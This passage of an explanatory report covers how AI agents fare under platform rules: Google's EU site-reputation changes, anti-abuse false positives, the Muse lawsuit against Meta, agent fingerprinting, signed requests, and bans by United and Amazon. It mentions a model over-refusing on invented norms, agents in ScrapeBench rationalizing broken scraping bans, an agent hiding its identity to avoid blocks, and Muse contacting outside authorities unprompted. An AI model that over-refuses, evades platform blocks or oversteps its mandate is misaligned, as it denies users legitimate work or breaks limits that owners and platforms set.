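In May 2026 Google offered the Commission changes to the policy but didn't publish the full terms, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). Google announced the outcome on August 28 in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). From August 30, manual actions under this policy would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Users elsewhere still see the effects of the penalty.

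A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor the new one, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). "Repeal" overstates the change. A voucher page that ranked well only because of its host may lose as much from being separated from that host as from a demotion, according to PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026). Google says a separated section doesn't lose the host's ranking signals immediately, so the full effect may take months to appear.

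The Commission had aimed to finish its investigation within twelve months, by November 2026. At the end of August it had neither found a breach nor announced that the case was closed, and it doesn't seem to have published a decision since. Nobody can therefore cite the case as a ruling on whether Google's policy was lawful.

### What the rule became under pressure

The rewritten policy reverses the November 2024 position on whether publishers' own editorial work counted, the question that mattered most to them.

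| | March 2024 | November 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the host's oversight matter? | Yes, the rule covers only pages without close oversight | No, if the aim is to exploit the host's ranking | Yes, it is the main question in a review |
| Effect of a violation | Manual action | Manual action | Manual action outside the EEA, possible separate ranking inside it |
| Ways to object | Reconsideration request | Reconsideration request | Reconsideration request, then mediation for eligible sites |

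A reviewer now asks whether the host contributed enough to a section to make it a real part of the site. Google says the reviewer may consider whether the section's design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for the content, and whether the same text appears on other sites.

Three worked examples show how Google would weigh these factors. In the first, a publisher runs a voucher section with a specialist company. The company's pages use different software, and some codes are available elsewhere. Google is still unlikely to act, because the publisher selects the offers, takes editorial responsibility, links to the section from its home page and handles readers' complaints. In the second, a business publication hosts an article that links to a marketplace for cannabis oil. The article names no author, doesn't disclose its commercial purpose, copies the marketplace's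 own text and can't be reached from any menu. Google would probably act against it outside the EEA. In the third, a freelancer writes a cooking section for a news site, with original interviews and links that earn a commission. Google is unlikely to act, even though the freelancer does similar work for other publishers.

Some publishers abandoned voucher partnerships and freelance shopping articles in 2024 and 2025. Under the new text, they could have kept many of these by supervising them properly.

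The railway shop's agent could apply this text fairly easily. Suppose the owner wants a hobby magazine to publish the shop's guide to buying a controller. The agent should suggest that the magazine edit the guide, name the shop as its author and place it among related articles. It shouldn't offer the same guide to five other sites. It should also ask the owner why the guide belongs in the magazine. A good reason is that the magazine's readers buy controllers. The policy forbids publishing the guide there to take advantage of the magazine's higher search ranking.

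Google explained all this without publishing a threshold. A spammer can copy the magazine's typeface and invent an author, but original work and real editorial supervision cost money, which removes much of the profit. The rewritten policy supports the view that a search engine can explain a rule about purpose in detail without showing spammers how to evade it. The four factors and the examples don't depend on any technology that Google lacked in 2024, but Google published them only after a regulator had threatened it with a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

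The procedure has improved less evenly. Google promises European sites, but not others, quick answers to reconsideration requests and more detailed reasons. As PPC Land notes, the August announcement didn't specify which sites are eligible for mediation, who would mediate, or whether the result would bind Google. It is also too early to tell whether reviewers apply the text consistently.

### How honest owners behave under hidden rules

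MetaFilter's removal of its advertisements was a superstitious fix, a change that someone makes on a guess and keeps because nothing shows whether it worked. Such fixes are common when a problem has many possible causes and results take months to appear. If traffic happens to rise afterwards, the owner credits the last change and recommends it to others. Much of the advice that Haughey found online probably originated this way.

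An agent is at least as prone to this as a person. If the shop's owner asks why visits have fallen, a language model can instantly produce five plausible causes, drawn from the same online advice. It would do better to check, as Sullivan did, whether each suspected cause fits the date of the fall. If none does, it should tell the owner that the cause is unknown. If the owner wants to try something anyway, the agent can suggest a change that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, unlike deleting forty product pages, and record what it changed and when.

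Over-caution is harder to notice. The publishers who cancelled freelance contracts gave up articles that Google allowed, and nobody could count the articles that were never written. Agents that over-refuse make a similar mistake, as did Claude Opus 5 when it inferred norms that didn't exist in the simulated café. People and models that can't tell exactly what is allowed tend to guess at the rules, and their guesses are sometimes much stricter than the real ones.

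Recovery often depended on being well known. BMW was back in three days, and MetaFilter's founder heard from Cutts himself. Large publishers had trade associations that could take their complaint to Brussels, while independent publishers only got a meeting. Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, complained that the Commission was protecting big publishers' income from spam while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that Google's algorithm changes had wiped out. His complaint is unfair to publishers with legitimate shopping sections, but he is right that big publishers are heard more readily. In 2014, Sullivan advised owners to earn so much respect that people would protest if their site disappeared from Google. That is good advice for a site with fifteen years of loyal readers but nearly useless for a new shop.

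### How far the comparison goes

These cases don't show how often search engines penalise honest sites. Reporters write about sites that readers know and sympathise with, while an obscure shop that Google demotes by mistake usually loses its customers without any press coverage. If 1% of the 4.3 million manual-action messages that Google sent in 2015 had been mistaken, there would have been 43,000 errors, and if 0.01% had been, 430. A dozen newspaper stories would be compatible with either figure. Owners who falsely claim to be innocent, on the other hand, make mistakes look more common than they are. To estimate the error rate, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of penalised sites, including obscure ones and those that an algorithm demoted without notice.

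The comparison with agents also fails because an agent may have much less time to respond. Haughey had a year and a half to compare dates, remove advertisements and write to Google. An agent that triggers a detection rule may have only minutes before the platform disables its account. The owner of a demoted site can keep repairing it and serving visitors who arrive by other routes, but an agent locked out of its account can't correct anything. An agent in the middle of a task therefore gains little from slow, careful diagnosis. It has to keep its pace low from the start and stop at the first sign of trouble.

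Agent developers have one advantage over Haughey, who could see only one site. A developer whose agents work for thousands of shops could compare the accounts that platforms block with those they leave alone, and find likely causes within days. A spammer with a hundred disposable sites learns the same way. The developer differs from the spammer if it responds by slowing its agents down and reporting false positives to the platform, rather than by working out how fast they can post without being caught.

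## Anti-abuse systems that mistake honest agents for abusers

Marketplaces and social networks use anti-abuse systems that lock accounts to stop spammers, ticket scalpers and thieves with stolen passwords. Honest agents resemble these abusers because both use software to do tasks faster than a person working by hand.

### What the systems look at

An anti-abuse system usually combines many signals into a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. It may show a CAPTCHA, ask the user to log in again, hide new posts or disable the account. Platforms keep the exact signals and thresholds secret for the same reason search engines do, but the general kinds of signals are well known.

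| Signal | What it often means | Why the railway shop's agent shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A script is filling in the forms | The agent completes a listing in seconds |
| Volume | A spammer is flooding the site | The owner wants all fifty listings online today |
| Repetition | Someone is sending one message to many people | The fifty descriptions share a template |
| New device or location | A thief has the password | The agent logs in from a data centre |
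| Browser characteristics | A program is controlling the browser | A program is controlling the browser |

One common check looks for "impossible travel", where an account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have made the journey in time. The account fails if the shop's owner logs in from home at nine and the agent logs in from another continent five minutes later. Gradient's *why web authentication breaks for ai agents* describes most such checks as ways of detecting humans. That description is fair, though Gradient has an interest in the complaint because it invests in companies that build browser agents.

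Agents also lack the limits that platforms expect of visitors. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes Cloudflare's observation that agents work around the clock, act in parallel and don't tire. An honest person usually shows one suspicious signal at a time, such as logging in from a hotel, but the shop's agent could show all five in its first hour.

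### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Even an accurate detector flags many honest accounts when abusers are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 (1%) are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts, or 9,500, and wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 honest ones, or 9,900. About 51% of the flagged accounts are therefore honest.

Now suppose agents run 10,000 of the honest accounts, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them because they show so many of the signals. The last column shows what happens if agents run 100,000 accounts.

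| | No agents | 10,000 accounts run by agents | 100,000 accounts run by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Honest accounts run by people, flagged | 9,900 | 9,800 | 8,900 |
| Honest accounts run by agents, flagged | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are innocent | 51% | 55% | 75% |

With 10,000 agents, the platform might not notice a problem, because its overall false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. But an honest owner who uses an agent is twenty times as likely to lose the account as one who doesn't. Agents run 1% of the honest accounts but 17% of the wrongly flagged ones. To see this, the platform would have to measure its errors for agents separately, which requires knowing which accounts agents run.

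The platform could raise its threshold, but then it would miss more abusers. Suppose the higher threshold catches 85% of abusers and halves both false-positive rates. With 10,000 agents, wrongly flagged accounts fall from 11,800 to 5,900, but another 1,000 abusers stay active. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each abuser does. In all these cases, a flag is weak evidence about any one account, so it is a better reason to ask the owner a question than to disable the account.

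### The Muse lawsuit

In November 2026, Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta for disabling his Facebook pages. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Thomas had been using Muse, Meta's own agent, to run parts of the business, including making and posting AI-generated videos. After he gave the agent access to his pages, Meta's moderation system flagged it as a suspected hacker and disabled the pages. Thomas markets only through Facebook ads, so new enquiries stopped for about a week. He claims he lost at least $25,000 in work and is seeking $75,000.

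Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) points out that Koebler's article contains no comment from Meta, so the reason for the suspension isn't confirmed. The generated videos may also have played a part. But if the system did mistake Muse for a hacker, the error was understandable, because unfamiliar software had started acting in a business's name, which also happens when a thief takes over an account. The system needed confirmation that the owner had agreed to this, and Meta was better placed than any other company to provide it, since it makes both products.

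Thomas says the agent then handled the whole dispute, including the lawsuit, though he signed the paperwork. It emailed Koebler four times and contacted lawyers, two federal regulators, the California attorney general and the FBI. Thomas says it also faxed the White House. A person at Meta got in touch only after Senator Tim Scott's office became involved, and Thomas soon had his accounts back. Like MetaFilter's founder, he reached a human by a route most owners would not find.

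### How well software can recognise agents

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether a website can tell agents from people. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents on it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, for 1,000 sessions each. They also recruited 56 students, who produced 546 sessions on their own computers.

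The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser, such as its fonts and screen size, and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse. This is called fingerprinting, because the combination can identify a visitor who gives no name. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify whether a session came from a human or an agent, and which agent, then tested it on the rest. The table gives its F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes.

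| Features used | Tasks seen in training | A task not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features alone did a poor job of distinguishing agents from people because several agents run on the same ordinary browser that people use. Behavioural features worked better. People typed more slowly and unevenly than agents and moved the pointer across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. With both kinds of features, the classifier reached nearly its best performance after only about a minute of activity.

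The perfect score doesn't show that a platform could use the classifier safely. The test set contained only about 109 human sessions. A detector that makes no mistakes in 109 cases could still wrongly flag up to 2.7% of human sessions, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would flag nearly 27,000 of the 990,000 honest accounts in the example. The students were also all undergraduates at one university. An older customer, or one who uses a screen reader or voice control, may type and click quite differently, and the experiment can't show how the classifier would treat them.

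*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on websites protected by common defences. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from people, and from each other, by combining details of the network connection and the browser. They didn't need to watch how the agents typed or clicked. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

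Both classifiers can detect that an agent is probably at work, but not whether it is abusing the platform by listing stolen goods or honestly listing model locomotives. A platform that treats every recognised agent as an abuser wrongly flags every honest agent it recognises. It could instead use the classifiers to help honest agents, for example by asking the owner to confirm the agent's access, or by applying a separate limit to agents and telling them what it is.

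### What an agent can do without knowing the rules

An agent can avoid many false positives without knowing any threshold. The crawlers that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues used to survey merchants' sites are a good model. They gave their name and a link to their operator, and sent about one request per second to each site, or waited up to two minutes between requests if the site's robots.txt specified a longer delay. They never solved a challenge or repeated a refused request under another identity.

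At that pace, the shop's agent would need about ten seconds to fetch ten product pages, so the owner loses nothing. Publishing takes longer, because fifty listings at ten a day take five days. The agent works at a human pace to limit the load on the site and give the platform time to object, and this isn't a disguise as long as it also identifies itself as an agent.

Using a platform's official API removes some of the guesswork. The first sign of trouble is normally an error message, not a locked account like Wennerberg's on eBay. The owner can also usually grant the agent API access in the account settings, which gives the platform a record that the owner agreed. The platform has no such record when an agent logs in with the owner's password.

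When an agent meets a block or a challenge, it should stop working on that platform and tell its owner what it was doing, the exact message it received and which parts of the job remain unfinished. It can reasonably continue if the platform's message includes instructions for doing so, such as slowing down or identifying itself. It shouldn't solve a CAPTCHA, because that would falsely present it as human. It also shouldn't try again from a new account, as a banned spammer would. Staufer and colleagues found that 16 of 30 products had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access websites.

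The agent can report this accurately only if it has kept a log. Each entry should record the time, the page, the action, the platform's response and the instruction the agent was following. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues rank an agent's own record as the weakest grade of evidence, since it shows only what the agent reports having seen. But a platform can compare the entries with its own records, and a match makes the owner's account much more believable.

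The agent can then use the log to draft an appeal for the owner to check and send. In a useful appeal to the marketplace, the owner would explain that an AI agent had been adding listings with their permission, list what it published and when, and confirm that they have suspended its access until the marketplace replies. The owner should send the appeal to the platform's own appeals channel first. If each of the 2,000 wrongly flagged agents in the example contacted ten offices, as Thomas's agent did, those offices would receive 20,000 messages about one platform's mistakes.

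But restraint is hard to recommend when the official channel doesn't work. Thomas got his pages back because his agent kept writing to people outside Meta. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to refuse agents politely and with a reason, and to give people a way to challenge what was done in their name. If platforms did this, agents would have less reason to write to outsiders such as senators.

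### How signed requests identify an agent

Since any program can copy an agent's name, Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses a cryptographic signature instead. An IETF working group adopted it as a draft in September 2026. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator, usually the company that provides it, creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
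2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting, and it expires, preferably within 24 hours.
3. The request also states the address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and stores the key for later visits. It can then log, limit, allow or block that operator's agents.

A site can also respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature, which gives an honest agent a way to answer a refusal.

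A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary scripted program can also use an authenticated agent's identity. In Thomas's case, a signature could have shown Facebook that the visitor was Muse, but not that Thomas had agreed, because a thief with his password could also have told Muse to log in.

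Signatures create another problem when millions of people use the same agent. A site that blocks a shared agent service after an attack may also block honest users "who just want to order pizza", as Cloudflare puts it. If 1% of a service's 10,000 users are abusive, blocking the service stops 100 abusers and shuts out 9,900 honest people. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now offers sites a hashed user ID, a code for one user of a shared agent, so that a site can act against that user alone.

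Adoption of request signing is uneven. Of the products Staufer and colleagues surveyed, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests at the end of 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has since begun signing some of its agent's requests, which Google calls experimental. Meta's Muse agent started signing around October 12, 2026, weeks before Thomas lost his pages, according to a DataDome researcher cited in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). The researcher, whose company sells bot detection, saw signatures on only a small number of requests. Meta had not announced the change, and nobody outside the company knows whether Facebook's own security checks read the signatures.

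### Whether identification makes agents easier to shut out

Some developers think identifying an agent only makes it easier to block, and Perplexity has refused to identify its shopping agent. The evidence so far supports them. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and was probably blocked because it identified itself.

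De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found the same pattern among merchants. Of the four large merchants they examined closely, three refused automated visitors that declared themselves. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites. In their wider survey, neither kind of declared visitor could read the home page at 8% of sports and venue sites, 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites. The travel figure comes from only 35 sites, but booking travel is one of the jobs people most often give to agents.

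So an agent takes a real risk today by identifying itself, but it may take a larger one by hiding. The methods in both fingerprinting studies could recognise every agent tested, so an agent can't count on staying hidden from a platform that tries to detect it. A platform that rejects a declared agent usually blocks it from some pages, but if the platform discovers an undeclared agent in a user's account, the agent looks like an intruder and the user may lose the account.

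The balance therefore depends on the job. If three of ten competitors turn away the shop's declared agent, the owner is missing three prices and can look them up personally. The marketplace account is worth far more than three prices, so the agent should be most open about itself there. The owner also learns from refusals which sites don't want agents, something a hidden agent never finds out.

Platforms could encourage honesty by rewarding agents that identify themselves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible two-tier web in which trusted, identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Cloudflare argues that sites won't be able to keep blocking agents once most traffic comes from them. Rijo notes that the company doesn't say when that will happen or how much traffic comes from agents now. Cloudflare also sells the tools that sites would then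 need.

The first tier could also exclude honest newcomers. Any developer can publish a key and sign requests without permission, but site operators still have to decide which signatures to trust. Agent Community objects that developers have to apply to a programme run by Cloudflare to turn their signatures into a widely trusted "green light". If a small developer's application fails, sites could still treat its agents like anonymous bots, even if it signs every request.

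## When the user wants what the platform forbids

A platform's written rules can bar an agent from a task even if the agent identifies itself properly. Suppose the owner of the railway shop plans to visit a trade fair in Chicago and tells the agent to book a seat on United Airlines. On November 11, 2026, United forbade agents from making such bookings, so the agent can't follow the owner's instruction without breaking the airline's contract.

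### Bans that name AI agents

United put the ban in its contract of carriage, which passengers accept by buying a ticket. According to *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* (Rijo, 2026), the new rule forbids using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from the airline, such as an upgrade. It appears in a list of prohibited practices next to hidden-city ticketing, where a passenger books a connecting flight because it is cheaper and leaves at the stopover.

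The contract defines an AI agent as any software that acts even partly on its own for a passenger, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions" (quoted in Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). So the shop's agent can't satisfy United by asking the owner to approve the payment.

The definition also mentions searching for flights, but the ban covers only tickets and purchases, so an agent that only looks up fares doesn't break the contract. It may still break United's website terms, which have required AI agents to have written permission since the same month. The agent has to read both documents to learn what it may do, and even then some cases are unclear. Schlappig thinks the wording could affect tools that search for seats available with frequent-flyer miles.

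United reserves the right to cancel without notice any reservation that an agent makes. Rijo adds that a general clause on penalties lets the airline delete a passenger's miles, charge the full value of the ticket or refuse to board the passenger. The clause gives the older ticketing tricks as examples and doesn't name AI agents, so nobody knows yet whether United would impose these penalties for an agent's booking. Any penalty would fall on the passenger rather than the agent's developer.

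United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons for the rule. Passengers who share their passwords with an assistant may expose sensitive information, the assistant may buy something by mistake, and a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing banned, such as explosives. These concerns are real, but the rule goes well beyond them. A traveller who logs in personally and approves the fare hasn't shared a password or bought anything by mistake. The baggage confirmation is a reason to require a human at check-in, which often happens weeks after the purchase.

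*United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) describes the ban as the first such move by a US airline. Retailers had already started restricting agents. In October 2026, Williams-Sonoma, which sells cookware and furniture, emailed its customers new terms. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that customers may not let any agent use their accounts or buy things for them without the company's written permission. The terms also make customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, "whether or not you authorized that activity", so if an agent misunderstands its instructions and orders ten stand mixers, the customer has to sort it out. The company's own agent, Olive, seems to be the only one it allows.

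The large marketplaces have been somewhat more flexible. eBay's user agreement of February 2026 bans automated access without eBay's permission, including any process that places orders "without human review". This general ban still seems to cover an agent that places an order a human has reviewed, though a buyer could read the example as allowing it. Amazon's terms for sellers, revised in March 2026, allow software agents to work in a seller's account if they identify themselves, follow Amazon's policy on agents and stop when Amazon tells them to.

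| Platform | What the terms restrict | What would make an agent acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | Booking, changing or buying anything through an AI agent | United's authorisation, if it grants any |
| Williams-Sonoma | Agents that use a customer's account or buy for a customer | The company's written permission |
| eBay | Automated access, including orders without human review | eBay's permission, and possibly human review |
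| Amazon, for sellers | Agents that don't identify themselves or don't stop on request | Meeting Amazon's conditions |

The shop's agent could therefore manage the owner's listings on Amazon openly, but it couldn't buy the owner a frying pan from Williams-Sonoma.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Whether a platform can enforce such a ban in court depends partly on who is visiting the website when an agent shops for someone. The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant.

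Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Identifying the Assistant as an agent in this string would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

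The appeals court's opinion, by Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, sets out how the Assistant shops:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to find on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
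5. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and requests the next page.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and this turned out to decide the appeal.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

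On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which applies while the case is pending. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission and without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision. Power Ventures had sent messages through Facebook with users' consent and continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The appeals court held Power Ventures liable, so a user's consent did not replace the platform's.

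The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the injunction while it considered the appeal.

On August 4, three judges of that court overturned the injunction. They were the first federal appeals judges to apply the CFAA to an AI agent that acts for users, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

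The judges asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) means entering them. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because its servers determine what the Assistant does next. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address even though the customer, not Apple, is the one shopping. The judges ruled for Perplexity on this question. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and they read that word as covering people and organisations, whereas they classed the Assistant as a tool. They concluded that the user enters Amazon's system with the tool's help, and that on these facts Perplexity doesn't enter it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

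They also found support in the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity had broken it, a customer who switched on the Assistant could have been guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to such prosecution.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who chose to use it might not blame Amazon for that.

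The ruling was a relief to critics of the injunction. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called Judge Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. His criticism seems harsh, given that the appeals judges themselves found little or no case law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions and thought *Power Ventures* differed from this case in several respects.

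Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, leaving the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the appeal concerned only the injunction.

### What the ruling left open

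The decision doesn't give agents a right to shop on Amazon. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms, and that the judges did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers wrongs such as trespass. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* advises developers that they may also face contract claims.

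The result might also depend on where an agent's browser runs. The Assistant ran in a browser on the user's computer, but many agents use one in their developer's data centre, which sends requests straight to the website. Cooley warns that these agents carry a greater risk, because the developer may be the one that accesses the site. So if the shop's agent buys a box of track from the owner's laptop, its developer is fairly safe from the CFAA, but if it makes the same purchase from the cloud, the developer may not be. The seller receives the same order either way, so the distinction matters for the law on hacking but is little help in deciding how an agent should behave.

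The ruling protects an agent's developer better than it protects the customer who relies on the agent. The judges decided that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, but they didn't decide whether Amazon has authorised a user who brings an agent. They thought criminal liability unlikely on these facts. But the user is the one who has a contract with Amazon, and a user who breaks it can lose the account or, in principle, have to pay damages.

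Companies that want to keep agents out now have a good reason to rewrite their contracts. The Williams-Sonoma terms came two months after the ruling and United's a month later. The airlines' trade association had filed a brief in the case, so the industry was following it. Neither company has said that the ruling prompted its change, and United's statement doesn't mention the ruling.

### Reasons to respect a platform's ban

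The simplest reason is that the user agreed to the terms. If the user had promised United in person not to send an agent, most people would expect an honest assistant to help keep that promise. But the actual agreement is much weaker, because a passenger accepts United's contract just by buying a ticket, and if an agent buys it, the passenger may never have seen the page that links to the contract. Agreement carries more weight when a company makes an effort to tell people about its terms, as Williams-Sonoma did with its emails.

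The user's own interest is a better reason. An agent that ignores a ban risks something that belongs to its user. Suppose the agent saves the owner fifteen minutes by booking a $600 ticket, with a 2% chance that United will detect this and cancel it. The expected loss is $12 if United keeps the money, and more if the owner has to buy another seat at the last minute or misses the fair. Some owners would accept that risk and others wouldn't, but an agent that doesn't mention it makes the decision for them.

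Agents also burden other people by slowing pages, setting off false alarms and taking up moderators' time. Evasion alone causes part of this burden. Judge Chesney noted that Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. A retailer recovers the cost of that work from all its customers, including those who have never used an agent.

Finally, a platform that can trust agents doesn't have to ban them all. Suppose a retailer earns $5 from an ordinary purchase by an agent and loses $100 on an abusive one, such as an order placed with a stolen card. If it can't tell the two apart, it gains from admitting agents only if fewer than about 4.8% of their purchases are abusive (5 divided by 105). At 6%, out of every 100 purchases, it earns $470 on the 94 honest ones and loses $600 on the other six, so a ban saves it $130. If honest agents identified themselves and followed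 the rules, the retailer could accept the 94 honest purchases and refuse the other six. The true break-even point is lower than 4.8%, because many customers would have bought the same thing without an agent.

Under this argument, honest agents should behave well now in return for access later, but platforms haven't promised that access. United's rule applies equally to an agent that identifies itself, asks for approval and makes no mistakes. Developers can reasonably ask what they would gain by complying, since United offers no conditions they could meet to gain access. Amazon's terms for sellers give them a much better reason to comply.

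### Reasons to doubt a platform's ban

A company writes its terms of service alone and can change them overnight. Customers can't negotiate them, and hardly anyone reads them. A ban on agents in those terms shows what the company wants, but it isn't evidence that the ban is fair or prevents harm.

Companies may also want to protect their income. According to Jones Day, Perplexity argued that Amazon had sued to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle won't look at the sponsored ones. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Williams-Sonoma has one called Olive. A customer who is allowed to use only the seller's agent can't be sure that it will mention a better price elsewhere.

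But a commercial motive doesn't make a rule illegitimate. Advertising pays for many sites, including small forums that couldn't survive without it, and a shop doesn't have to let competitors' salespeople in. The motive matters more when the company is so large that customers can't easily go elsewhere, because a ban can then determine which agents succeed, regardless of their quality.

Bans can also burden disabled people. A man with a severe tremor may find it exhausting to work through an airline's booking pages, and an agent that takes spoken instructions could do it for him. United's definition appears to cover this agent even if he approves every step. Software that only reads the page aloud isn't affected, because it takes no action. US regulations already require airlines to make their websites accessible, which should reduce the need for an agent, but booking on an accessible website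 can still take dozens of actions. United doesn't mention disabled passengers in its statement. A narrow exception for them would do the airline little harm, though the airline would need a way to stop everyone else from claiming it.

These objections show that a ban isn't automatically right, but they don't show that the agent should be the one to overrule it. An agent working for a buyer can find a selfish motive behind almost any rule a seller sets, and the agents in ScrapeBench had already rationalized breaking plainly worded bans on scraping.

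### Law-following AI and private rules

In *Law-Following AI*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. A capable agent could use computers to commit crimes on request, as people already do, so an agent with unlimited loyalty could become a perfect henchman. They argue that an agent should be loyal only within the law, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They also argue that language models can now read and reason about laws as written, so programmers don't have to translate laws into code, as earlier scholars expected they would. They propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on companies.

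Their proposal centres on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and it doesn't easily apply to an airline's contract. A legislature debates a law, voters can replace the legislature, and courts can strike the law down or make exceptions. United needed none of this to change its contract. The state also punishes crimes because it wants nobody to commit them, while a person who breaks a contract normally owes the other side compensation. Some lawyers defend breaking a contract when everyone is better off after the compensation. An agent that treated every clause like criminal law would therefore treat breaches of contract more strictly than the law does.

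But private rules and laws overlap. A marketplace's ban on selling stolen goods repeats the criminal law. Since 2019, California has prohibited using bots that mislead people about being bots in order to sell them something, so an agent that secretly promotes the shop in a forum might break both the forum's rule and the state's. A court can also order someone to obey a contract, and a law-following agent would then have to comply.

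The argument about henchmen partly applies to private rules too. Dishonest employers are restrained in part by employees who refuse to help them, whether with crimes or with cheating. An employee who would never commit fraud might also refuse to post fake questions in a hobby forum, even where no law forbids it, mainly because the posts deceive people and only secondarily because they break the forum's terms. So a law-following agent should give private rules some weight, depending on what the rule protects and whom a violation would hurt.

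Developers' policies differ on this. Anthropic forbids customers to circumvent other platforms' terms, while OpenAI mentions only limits on its own services in the guidance for its browsing agent.

### A graded response to three rules

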